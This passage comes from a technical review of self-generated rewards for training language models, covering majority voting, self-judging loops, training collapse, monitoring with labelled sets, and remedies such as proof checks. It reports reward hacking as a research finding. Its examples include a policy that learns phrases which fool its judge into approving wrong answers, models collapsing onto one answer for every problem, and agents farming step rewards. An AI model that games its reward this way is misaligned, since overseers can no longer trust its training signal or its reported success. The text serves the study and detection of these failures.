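$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong label. One question's misdirected error has typical length $s_e$, and its gold gradient has typical length $s_g$. The coherence $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors from different questions align, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction, and $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the gold gradients.

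Consider a batch of 256 questions, 40% of them with wrong labels, in which every error and every gold gradient has length 1, there is no shrinkage, and the gold coherence is 0.02. Even this slight alignment gives the gold gradients a sum of length about 39. If the 102 or so errors have unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk to a length of only about 10, so the misdirection is 0.26 and the cosine is 0.97. If the errors have a coherence of 0.04, their sum has a length of about 23 and the cosine drops to 0.87.

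| Questions in the batch | Cosine, error coherence 0 | Cosine, error coherence 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 2,560 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

A larger batch almost eliminates the effect of unrelated errors, but it can't reduce the misdirection from shared errors below $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.57 here. A cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees, so a single step would still make progress. But a shared error may point the same way at the next step too, and add up over the whole run.

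### Measurements on five models

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of every response and combined the gradients into updates using different rewards. Even two gold updates are far from parallel when they come from different questions, so they split the questions in half and measured the cosine between the majority-vote update from one half and the gold update from the other. The cosine between the two halves' gold updates shows how high this value could reasonably be.

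They also estimated what the cosine would be with an unlimited number of questions. The estimate is $X/\sqrt{YZ}$, where $X$ is the cosine between majority vote on one half and gold on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between gold on the two halves, and $Z$ is the cosine between majority vote on the two halves. Random error can push the estimate above 1.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Estimate without sampling noise (95% interval) |
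|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

For all five models, the estimates are compatible with identical directions. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while the intervals for the Llama models include a true cosine of about 0.93.

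The errors also had almost no common direction. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the others. The majority-vote errors had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

These comparisons leave out questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, because the answer key produces no gradient there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. Voting can still produce a gradient on a question that the model always gets wrong. When Wilson and colleagues put the questions back, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimate for an unlimited number of questions was still 0.985. A real training step is therefore noisier than the table shows.

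### Random flips and shared rules

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the answer key. They flipped rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Both methods flipped roughly the same share of rewards. The table shows the estimated cosine with the gold update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
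|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30% random flips, the update kept its direction, though that estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. With about the same share flipped based on length, the update pointed slightly away from the gold update.

Random flips still slow learning. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the gold update, so at a 30% flip rate it is 40% as long.

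The same experiment compared ways of choosing a label from the model's own answers. Majority voting gave 7.5% of responses the wrong reward and had a cosine of 0.997. Using the answer from one randomly chosen response was wrong 18.9% of the time and had a cosine of 0.961. Random choice favours frequent answers on every question, including those where the majority is correct, so its errors are more alike.

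Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in their synthesis. For random errors, they scale the learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the rate of wrongly accepted answers and $\rho^-$ the rate of wrongly rejected ones. When both rates equal $\varepsilon$, this is the same $1 - 2\varepsilon$. In one of the studies, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, the grader wrongly accepted responses with a "python" trigger, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

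Other studies in the synthesis fit the theory less well. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. In a study that used a model's own wrong answers as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, with an average drop of 9.8 points when all the labels were wrong. Majority-vote errors are also the model's own wrong answers, so even if they barely affect the direction of one update, they may do more damage over a full training run.

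Gupta and Joshi also define the structure of an error differently. They ask whether the policy can learn to trigger it, while Wilson and colleagues measure whether the current errors line up. An error that is rare at first can pass Wilson and colleagues' test and still become common during training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give an extreme example, in which a model learns to answer "0" to every maths problem. A measurement before training would probably miss this, because almost no responses do it yet. Once "0" is the most common answer, voting rewards it on every question. When all the responses say "0", every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer provides a signal that could reverse the change.

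Zhang and colleagues' alternative also rewards the reasoning. It counts the intermediate steps at which the response's final answer is already more likely than the other sampled answers. With Llama 3.2 3B, it reached 51.2% on a maths benchmark, compared with 51.8% for training on correct answers. But the count depends on the model's own probabilities, so the method could still reward a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability.

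### Where training on the answer key stays ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority voting and once with the answer key, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the majority-vote update still contained 98% of the answer-key update and differed from it in direction by only 14 degrees, yet the two runs had different results on MATH-500.

| Measure | Gain with majority vote | Gain with answer key |
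|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority among 64 | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Voting delivered about 90% of the answer key's gain on single responses, but only about a quarter of its gain on the majority answer. This supports much of the sharpening account, since the model mostly became more likely to give an answer it already favoured. But sharpening fixed preferences can't explain why, of the 66 hardest-level problems with a wrong majority before training, 13 had a correct majority afterwards. That is about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples, and the model had not trained on these problems.

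The answer key's lead probably doesn't come from noise within each batch, because doubling the batch size did not close the gap. Part of the gap may come from errors at different steps being weakly correlated, which made them accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The average cosine between these errors was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold updates.

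Wilson and colleagues describe the equivalence as local: it holds for each update but not for the run as a whole. They trained only one kind of model and for just 26 steps, whereas collapse can take hundreds. The outputs of the majority-vote run became much more random after step 15, and the analysis doesn't cover those later steps.

Their result also depends on up-to-date labels. When they relabelled the responses at step 20 with the original model's majority answers, the labels were correct on 33% of questions instead of 35%, but the update contained only 63% of the gold update instead of 98%. Measuring label accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

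### Models that judge their own responses

Most requests to a language model have no short answer to vote on. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training loop for these requests. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores them itself by following a grading instruction. It then trains on pairs of higher-scored and lower-scored responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scored response relative to the other. The updated model writes and grades the next set of responses.

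Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds with Llama 2 70B, and the model got better both at following instructions and at judging responses. The final model overtook an early version of GPT-4 on a public leaderboard. The improvement in judging mattered because this kind of loop can continue only while the judge is good enough to grade the new responses.

Smaller models found this harder. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, worked with models of about 7 billion parameters and found that performance fell from the first round when the models scored responses by following a grading prompt. They used a reward calculated from the model's probabilities instead:

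$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler version, in which the reward is just $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. That reward prefers whatever the model already finds likely, much as a vote does.

CREAM tries to keep the model from learning too much from unreliable rankings. The current model and the one from the previous round both rank the same five responses to each prompt. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation described earlier, measures how well the rankings agree, and the system converts it into a consistency rate $C = (\tau + 1)/2$. If the two rankings agree on 7 of the 10 pairs, $\tau$ is 0.4 and $C$ is 0.7. The system then trains on the best and worst responses, treating the best as preferred with weight $C$ and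 the worst as preferred with weight $1 - C$. At $C = 0.5$, the two cancel and the model learns no preference.

The comparison method, called Oracle, scores responses with a separate reward model and the correct labels from the training tasks. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering and maths tests.

| Method | Llama 3: start | Llama 3: round 1 | Llama 3: round 2 | Llama 2: start | Llama 2: round 1 | Llama 2: round 2 |
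|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-reward | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| *CREAM* | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Oracle | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

With Llama 3, CREAM finished ahead of Oracle, but their best scores were almost equal. Oracle had reached 83.1% a round earlier and then fell, mostly because of one maths test. With the weaker Llama 2, CREAM prevented the steep decline seen with plain self-reward but gained only about 1 point, while Oracle gained 10. Checking the model against an earlier version of itself could limit the damage from bad rankings but couldn't replace the information in the correct labels.

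As with self-alignment, consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. With Llama 3, CREAM's rankings in consecutive rounds had a consistency rate of 0.92 by the end, but CREAM ranked at most about 70% of pairs with known answers correctly. It also averages $C$ over all prompts, so a pair that the two models rank in opposite orders gets the same weight as a pair they agree on.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses another weakness of earlier self-rewarding methods, their poor performance in mathematics. The model judges individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses. This could help locate a mistake, but the model is still judging its own work.

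### When the judge learns from its own mistakes

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage comes from wrong labels and how much from retraining the judge on them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond safely and used GPT-5 as the oracle. At the start, the model's judgements of its own responses matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. After three rounds, GPT-5's score for the quality of the model's responses had risen from 89.9% to 92.2%.

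Zhu and colleagues then flipped a random 15% of the correct verdicts, which reduced agreement to 72.1%. Quality fell by 13.3 points over three rounds. Only about half a point of that fall came from the first update, so the corrupted labels did little immediate harm. The other 12.8 points were lost after the first update, compared with only 0.1 points over the same period in a control run that kept the judge frozen.

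This fits the idea that random errors mostly cancel within an update. The self-judging run did much worse, presumably because the small initial damage also made the model a worse judge, and its new mistakes were no longer random. When initial agreement was only 17%, both runs lost about 30 points in the first update. Quality then fell another 6.0 points in the run with the frozen judge and 48.8 in the self-judging run.

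The point at which the loop starts to fail depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, quality barely improved when agreement started at 80.6%, and fell when it started lower. A smaller Llama model failed over a different range of starting agreement, so 80% isn't a general safety threshold.

A judge's errors are more likely than a vote's to push the model in the same direction. If the most common answer is wrongly 12 on one maths problem and wrongly 30 on another, the two mistakes need not be related. But a judge that gives longer responses higher scores can reward unnecessary length in a recipe, a legal summary and a piece of code, and all three gradients then make the model wordier. The judging prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes an instruction not to be influenced by the length of the responses, their order or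 the names of the assistants. Each of these biases could affect every prompt in a batch.

Wilson and colleagues tested a separate reward model trained to recognise good responses, not a model judging its own. Its errors had a coherence of 0.054, compared with 0.0003 for majority voting on the same responses. The estimated cosine with gold was still 0.982, an angle of about 11 degrees. That is small for one update, but a stable preference for a certain kind of response would push the updates in the same direction at every step. A reward for confident output did worse on the two Llama models, with cosines of 0.76 and 0.79 even after the researchers controlled for length.

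Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily remove the errors they share. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdict was worth only about two independent votes.

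## Recognising and correcting a breakdown

When a model grades its own answers, its reward usually keeps rising through a breakdown, so the training log looks like that of a successful run. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did when training used an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. At that point, both the self-generated reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped.

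The jump occurred because the collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A majority-vote reward gives the maximum reward for this, because all the sampled answers match. The model described earlier that answered "0" to every maths problem earned its reward in the same way. Voting helps early on, probably because solving problems is at first an easier way to raise agreement than giving one answer to everything.

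### When collapse comes

He et al. measured the damage by reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the same reward from the majority vote as from the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite one of these runs, in which the majority-vote reward kept rising although, after roughly 260 steps, reward accuracy was down to 0.48 from a starting value of about 0.80. At He et al.'s default of 64 problems per step, 260 steps is about one pass through the DAPO dataset.

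In one study, researchers tuned four settings, including the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem, for five kinds of self-generated reward. Some settings postponed the collapse, but nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The size of the training set mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. He et al. suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise individual answers without changing how it reasons in general. If so, voting is fairly safe for adapting a model to a small test set but much riskier on a large training corpus.

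Whether and when reward accuracy collapses also depends on the starting model. Reward accuracy was close to zero by step 40 for Llama 3.1 8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it stayed above 0.8 for a Qwen model that had already trained on worked reasoning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on the answer key. He et al. therefore propose using a short voting run to choose a model, and write that this needs no labels. But they define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, which can't be computed without an answer key.

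Different rewards fail in different ways. A reward based on the probability of the whole response favours very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led to repetitive text. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a yes-or-no judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. Response length is therefore worth recording, although a normal length doesn't rule out a collapse.

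### Monitoring with a labelled set

A small set of questions with trusted answers is enough to detect a large breakdown:

1. Before training, set aside at least 100 labelled questions from the same source as the training questions, and never train on them.
2. At regular intervals, sample several responses to each question and compute both the self-generated reward and the oracle reward.
3. Plot both rewards on one chart, with reward accuracy and the KL divergence from the starting model.
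4. Record how many different answers the model gives, both to each question and across all the questions.
5. Save the model at every check, so that there is an earlier version to return to.

The number of questions determines how small a fall the set can detect. Suppose reward accuracy on 100 questions falls from 0.80 to 0.48, counting one response per question. Dividing the fall by its standard error gives

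$$\frac{0.80-0.48}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{100}+\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{100}}}=\frac{0.32}{0.064}=5.0$$

A fall of five standard errors is almost never due to chance. But a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 would be only 1.3 standard errors, and it would take about 500 questions for a fall of that size to reach three.

Sampling more responses per question helps less than it seems. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's errors on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 800 responses to 100 questions carry about as much information as 170 independent ones.

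Frequent checks also create false alarms. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of healthy runs will have at least one. Raising the alarm only after a fall of three standard errors cuts this to about 3%.

Reward accuracy can fall and then recover. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began to exploit the checks, but it later recovered and settled above 0.5. The oracle reward rose throughout. Stopping at the first drop in reward accuracy would have lost most of the improvement, so the decision to stop training should be based on the oracle reward.

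Average accuracy can also hide damage. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, voting made models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learn to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Recording the results for each question would reveal these losses.

### Reading answer diversity

Measuring answer diversity requires no labels, but the result is easy to misread. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked the majority ratio, the share of responses that give the most common answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, this ratio rose much faster with rewards from voting than with rewards from the answer key. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off around step 125. But the ratio also rises when a model is learning to solve the problems, so a high ratio does not by itself show a breakdown.

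High diversity does not guarantee good generalisation either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models throughout training but generalised worse. Entropy is just as ambiguous, since it fell during He and colleagues' voting runs but was very high in the text produced by Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model. Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy as a sign of health.

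Comparing answers across questions is more informative. If 100 questions have 70 different correct answers but the model gives only five different answers, something has gone wrong, however confident or varied its text is. This check would catch the model that always answers "0", even without the answer key.

A training reward that reaches its maximum very quickly is another warning sign. With only eight training problems and correct labels, Llama 3.2 3B came within 1% of its highest reward by step 55 and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points, although some of that gain may come from having seen the benchmark before. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model had mostly memorised the problems. When they corrupted between 0% and 90% of the labels, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level, so the training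 reward alone would not have shown that the labels were bad.

### A wrong reward or one that is hard to learn from

A low success rate doesn't show whether reward code favours the wrong behaviour or gives the agent too little help finding the right one.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines this in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In its DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed in two ways. One was reward flooding, where small rewards at every step together outweigh the reward for finishing. One draft gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and finished only about 5% of its attempts. If an attempt lasted 200 steps and the reward for finishing was 1, walking in circles could earn up to 4.

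In other drafts the model misread the interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action or referring to a data field that didn't exist. These errors disappeared from the accepted rewards once the prompt described the interface completely. A third, rarer fault was weak shaping, in which the bonuses for partial progress were too small to guide the agent.

After a probe run of 500 episodes, the system applies two rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The second pattern can occur even when the reward is correct. DoorKey's own sparse reward is aligned with the task, yet agents trained on it for 3,000 episodes succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

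The rules are rough. Multiplying a reward by ten could trigger the first rule's warning without changing which behaviour is best. That rule also failed on two simulated robot tasks, running and hopping, which have no success test. The recorded success rate was therefore always zero, while returns could reach about 2,000. The system reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms. Even in MiniGrid, switching off the rule raised success on the KeyCorridor task from 71% to 100%. That comparison used only three seeds, but it suggests that some of the warnings were false.

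A better test is to compare the returns of the policy's failures with those of a few successful attempts, which a person can record by hand or generate with a script that solves the task. If the failures earn higher returns, the reward needs repair. If the successes do, the policy has probably just not found them, and starting some attempts closer to the goal may help.

Retraining also helps locate the fault. The MiniGrid researchers trained agents on five rewards with five random seeds each. On DoorKey, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success, so rewriting a bad reward made sense. For the hopping robot, it explained only 7%, although the uncertainty was large. Training the robot on the default reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its return from 453 to 882, far above what any rewritten reward achieved.

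The same distinction applies to language models. If the self-generated reward scores known correct solutions below the model's own wrong answers, the problem is the reward. If the model never produces a correct answer, even a perfect answer key gives every response a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing. Rahman and colleagues left their smaller models out of a set of graph problems for this reason, since those models failed every problem in all 16 attempts.

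### Does diagnosis help more than retrying?

In MiniGrid, the full method shows the language model the failed reward, its scores, a list of common faults and a warning about the fault that the rules detected. The model can then rewrite the reward up to three times. This raised success on DoorKey to 97.6%, from 2.3% without shaping. Having several attempts might improve results by itself, so the researchers ran several controls.

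| Method | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One draft, with as many training episodes as the full method | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Rewrites based on scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Rewrites based on scores and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full method | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Rewriting from the scores alone helped little or not at all, so more attempts can't explain the whole improvement. Much of it came from the general list of faults, which is the same for every reward. Adding the specific warnings raised the averages by another 10 and 16 points, but with ten runs per method, either increase could be due to chance. The full method's lead over picking the best of three drafts is also uncertain.

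The refined rewards did not always help. On a task where the agent has to get through a gap in a stream of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 54.4% with a refined reward.

In a stricter comparison, the first draft was also written with the complete interface description and the list of faults. The table shows success rates before and after refinement.

| Language model | DoorKey: first draft | DoorKey: refined | KeyCorridor: first draft | KeyCorridor: refined |
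|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, the test had little chance of finding an effect because refinement improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. With only four differing runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125 before any correction. The gain of almost 16 points may be real, but it would take more runs to find out.

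A search without any diagnosis also did well. With Haiku and the same number of calls and episodes, it tested two drafts, chose between them by success rate and return, tested two revisions and kept the best reward. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, both higher than diagnostic refinement, though again not significantly. A good first prompt and a fair test of several candidates seem to provide most of the benefit.

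### What the remedies cost

The remedies for a model that grades itself differ mainly in how much trusted information they need. The label counts below assume a training set the size of DAPO.

| Remedy | Trusted labels | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 100 to 500, for monitoring | Regular checks, and any gains that later training would have brought |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | None in training, but some to choose its strength | Trial runs at different strengths |
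| Paired views of a question | None | Extra responses from a rephrased question or a second model |
| Answers shown to the judge | About 170 (1%) or 1,700 (10%) | Labelling |
| Labels for targeted problems | About 3,500 (20%) | Labelling and choosing the problems |
| Formal proof checks | None | Translating and proving answers |

Early stopping is the simplest correction. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' best model reached about 75% of the performance of a model trained with the answer key. Stopping keeps that gain, but the reward is still faulty, so further training would lead to the same collapse. Because the labelled set decides when training ends, the final score should come from a second labelled set. The geometric stopping rule discussed earlier needs no labels during training, but it often stops training too soon.

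Penalties for leaving the starting policy have not reliably prevented collapse in voting runs. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed despite a small KL penalty, and tuning the penalty did not solve the problem for He and colleagues. A much stronger penalty would presumably prevent collapse by preventing most learning. The same difficulty appeared in the students' robot experiments described earlier, where only a weak pull towards the reference policy helped with pick and place.

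Yang and colleagues penalise low diversity instead. When a question gets very few different answers relative to the number of responses, their method reduces that question's influence on training. They combine this with votes weighted by the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 51.6% with ordinary voting to about 54%. Training directly on the benchmarks' answers gave 78.7%. The penalty also reduces the influence of questions on which the model's responses agree because they are correct.

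### Paired views and extra judges

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, try to make false agreement harder to reach. In their first version, the model answers each question and a rephrased copy. The majority answer to the copy becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. A model that bases its answer on incidental wording will often lose its reward.

In the second version, the labels come from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step the teacher's parameters become

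$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{model}}$$

By the end of training, $\alpha$ has risen to 1 and the teacher has stopped changing, whereas at a constant 0.99 it would move halfway to a fixed model in 69 steps. Freezing the teacher probably explains much of the stability, because a model that starts answering "0" to everything late in training can no longer change it. A third version combines the teacher with rephrased questions.

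Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on four benchmarks. The averages below come from their published scores.

| Source of the labels | Average of four maths benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 48.2% |
| Rephrased questions | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| Slow teacher | 60.3% | 49.6% |
| Both | 59.9% | 49.6% |
| Answer key | 60.3% | 51.3% |

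Paired views appear to match the answer key only because they beat it by 4 to 6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On the other three benchmarks together, they closed only about 30% to 44% of the gap between voting and the answer key. All three versions did slightly worse than voting on AIME 2024, though by less than one problem on average.

Neither view brings in outside information. If the model misunderstands a concept, it will probably make the same mistake when the question is reworded, and an early copy of the model will make it too. A model that already answers "0" to everything would earn full reward from rephrased questions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, without an external signal, stabilisers delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is consistently wrong.

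Adding judges has the same weakness. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K by prompting a judge with "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the answer key. Much longer training led to a collapse. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the judge to approve wrong solutions.

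Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted, and the judges' errors were consistent enough to add up across a batch instead of cancelling out.

Training the judge to resist known tricks is more promising. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses caused by wrongful approvals. But a new search found strings that still fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time. The study covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

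### Adding a little oracle data

A small amount of outside information can help where extra judges could not. In the Gran Turismo study, one set of human comments per round did much to keep the agents within the conduct limits. Rentschler and Roberts tested the equivalent for a self-judging model by putting the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a random share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly with 1%, over the long training run that had previously ended in collapse.

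1% was nearly enough, which is surprising because the persuasive phrases still worked on the other 99% of questions. The logarithm in the reward may explain this. A phrase that raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.095 to the reward. On a question where the judge has the answer, a wrong response might get a probability of 0.0001 and a correct one 0.99, a difference of 9.2 in reward. One such question could then influence training almost as much as a hundred others. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation would have removed most of this extra influence, but Rentschler and Roberts don't do this.

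Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtain correct answers for selected problems and use the model's own labels for the rest. They choose the problems before seeing the answers, based on an estimate of how reliable the model's own label is. Correct answers for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. If these runs used the usual reward of 0 or 1, the problems with supplied answers had no extra influence, which could explain why answers for randomly chosen problems helped so much less than in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment.

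The difference could also come from the data. GSM8K is easy enough for the model to pass 90%, so a few examples of what counts as correct may be enough. Nobody has shown that 1% would be enough on competition problems, with a reward of 0 or 1, or for open-ended writing. Someone with a fixed labelling budget should probably set aside the monitoring questions first, then use the rest on problems where the model's own label looks doubtful.

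Where the oracle takes too many resources to use at every training step, a loop can use it on only some of them. In the experiment described earlier, using the oracle on every second step prevented a collapse, but even at that rate the model still produced the pattern that fooled its usual checker.

### Checking answers with proofs

A proof checker provides outside information without human labels. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the majority vote only to propose an answer, then tries to prove that answer in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, the responses that gave this answer earn a reward. If the result is inconclusive, the system ignores the vote and uses a fallback reward that averages zero, so it does not reinforce the majority answer without a proof.

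According to Gupta and Joshi, training with proof checks nearly matched training on the answer key for three models. In one case, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with proof checks and 35.56 with the key. *JURY-RL* also reports that training with proof checks produced more varied responses than training on the key.

The method checks only the most common answer. In the earlier example, where four of 20 responses gave the wrong answer 12 and three gave the correct answer 15, Lean would not confirm 12, but the system would never test 15. The check can therefore stop the model from reinforcing a common mistake, but it does not then identify the correct answer.

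Errors can also enter when the question is translated into Lean. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean the same as the original problem. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for the translation and proof steps together, so about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong. These errors could become a problem if the model learned which kinds of question tend to produce a faulty translation.

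Weaker checks can help if the system doesn't rely on them too heavily. In another study from the synthesis, only 25% to 39% of the answers a software tool approved were correct. Weighting votes by the tool's verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.
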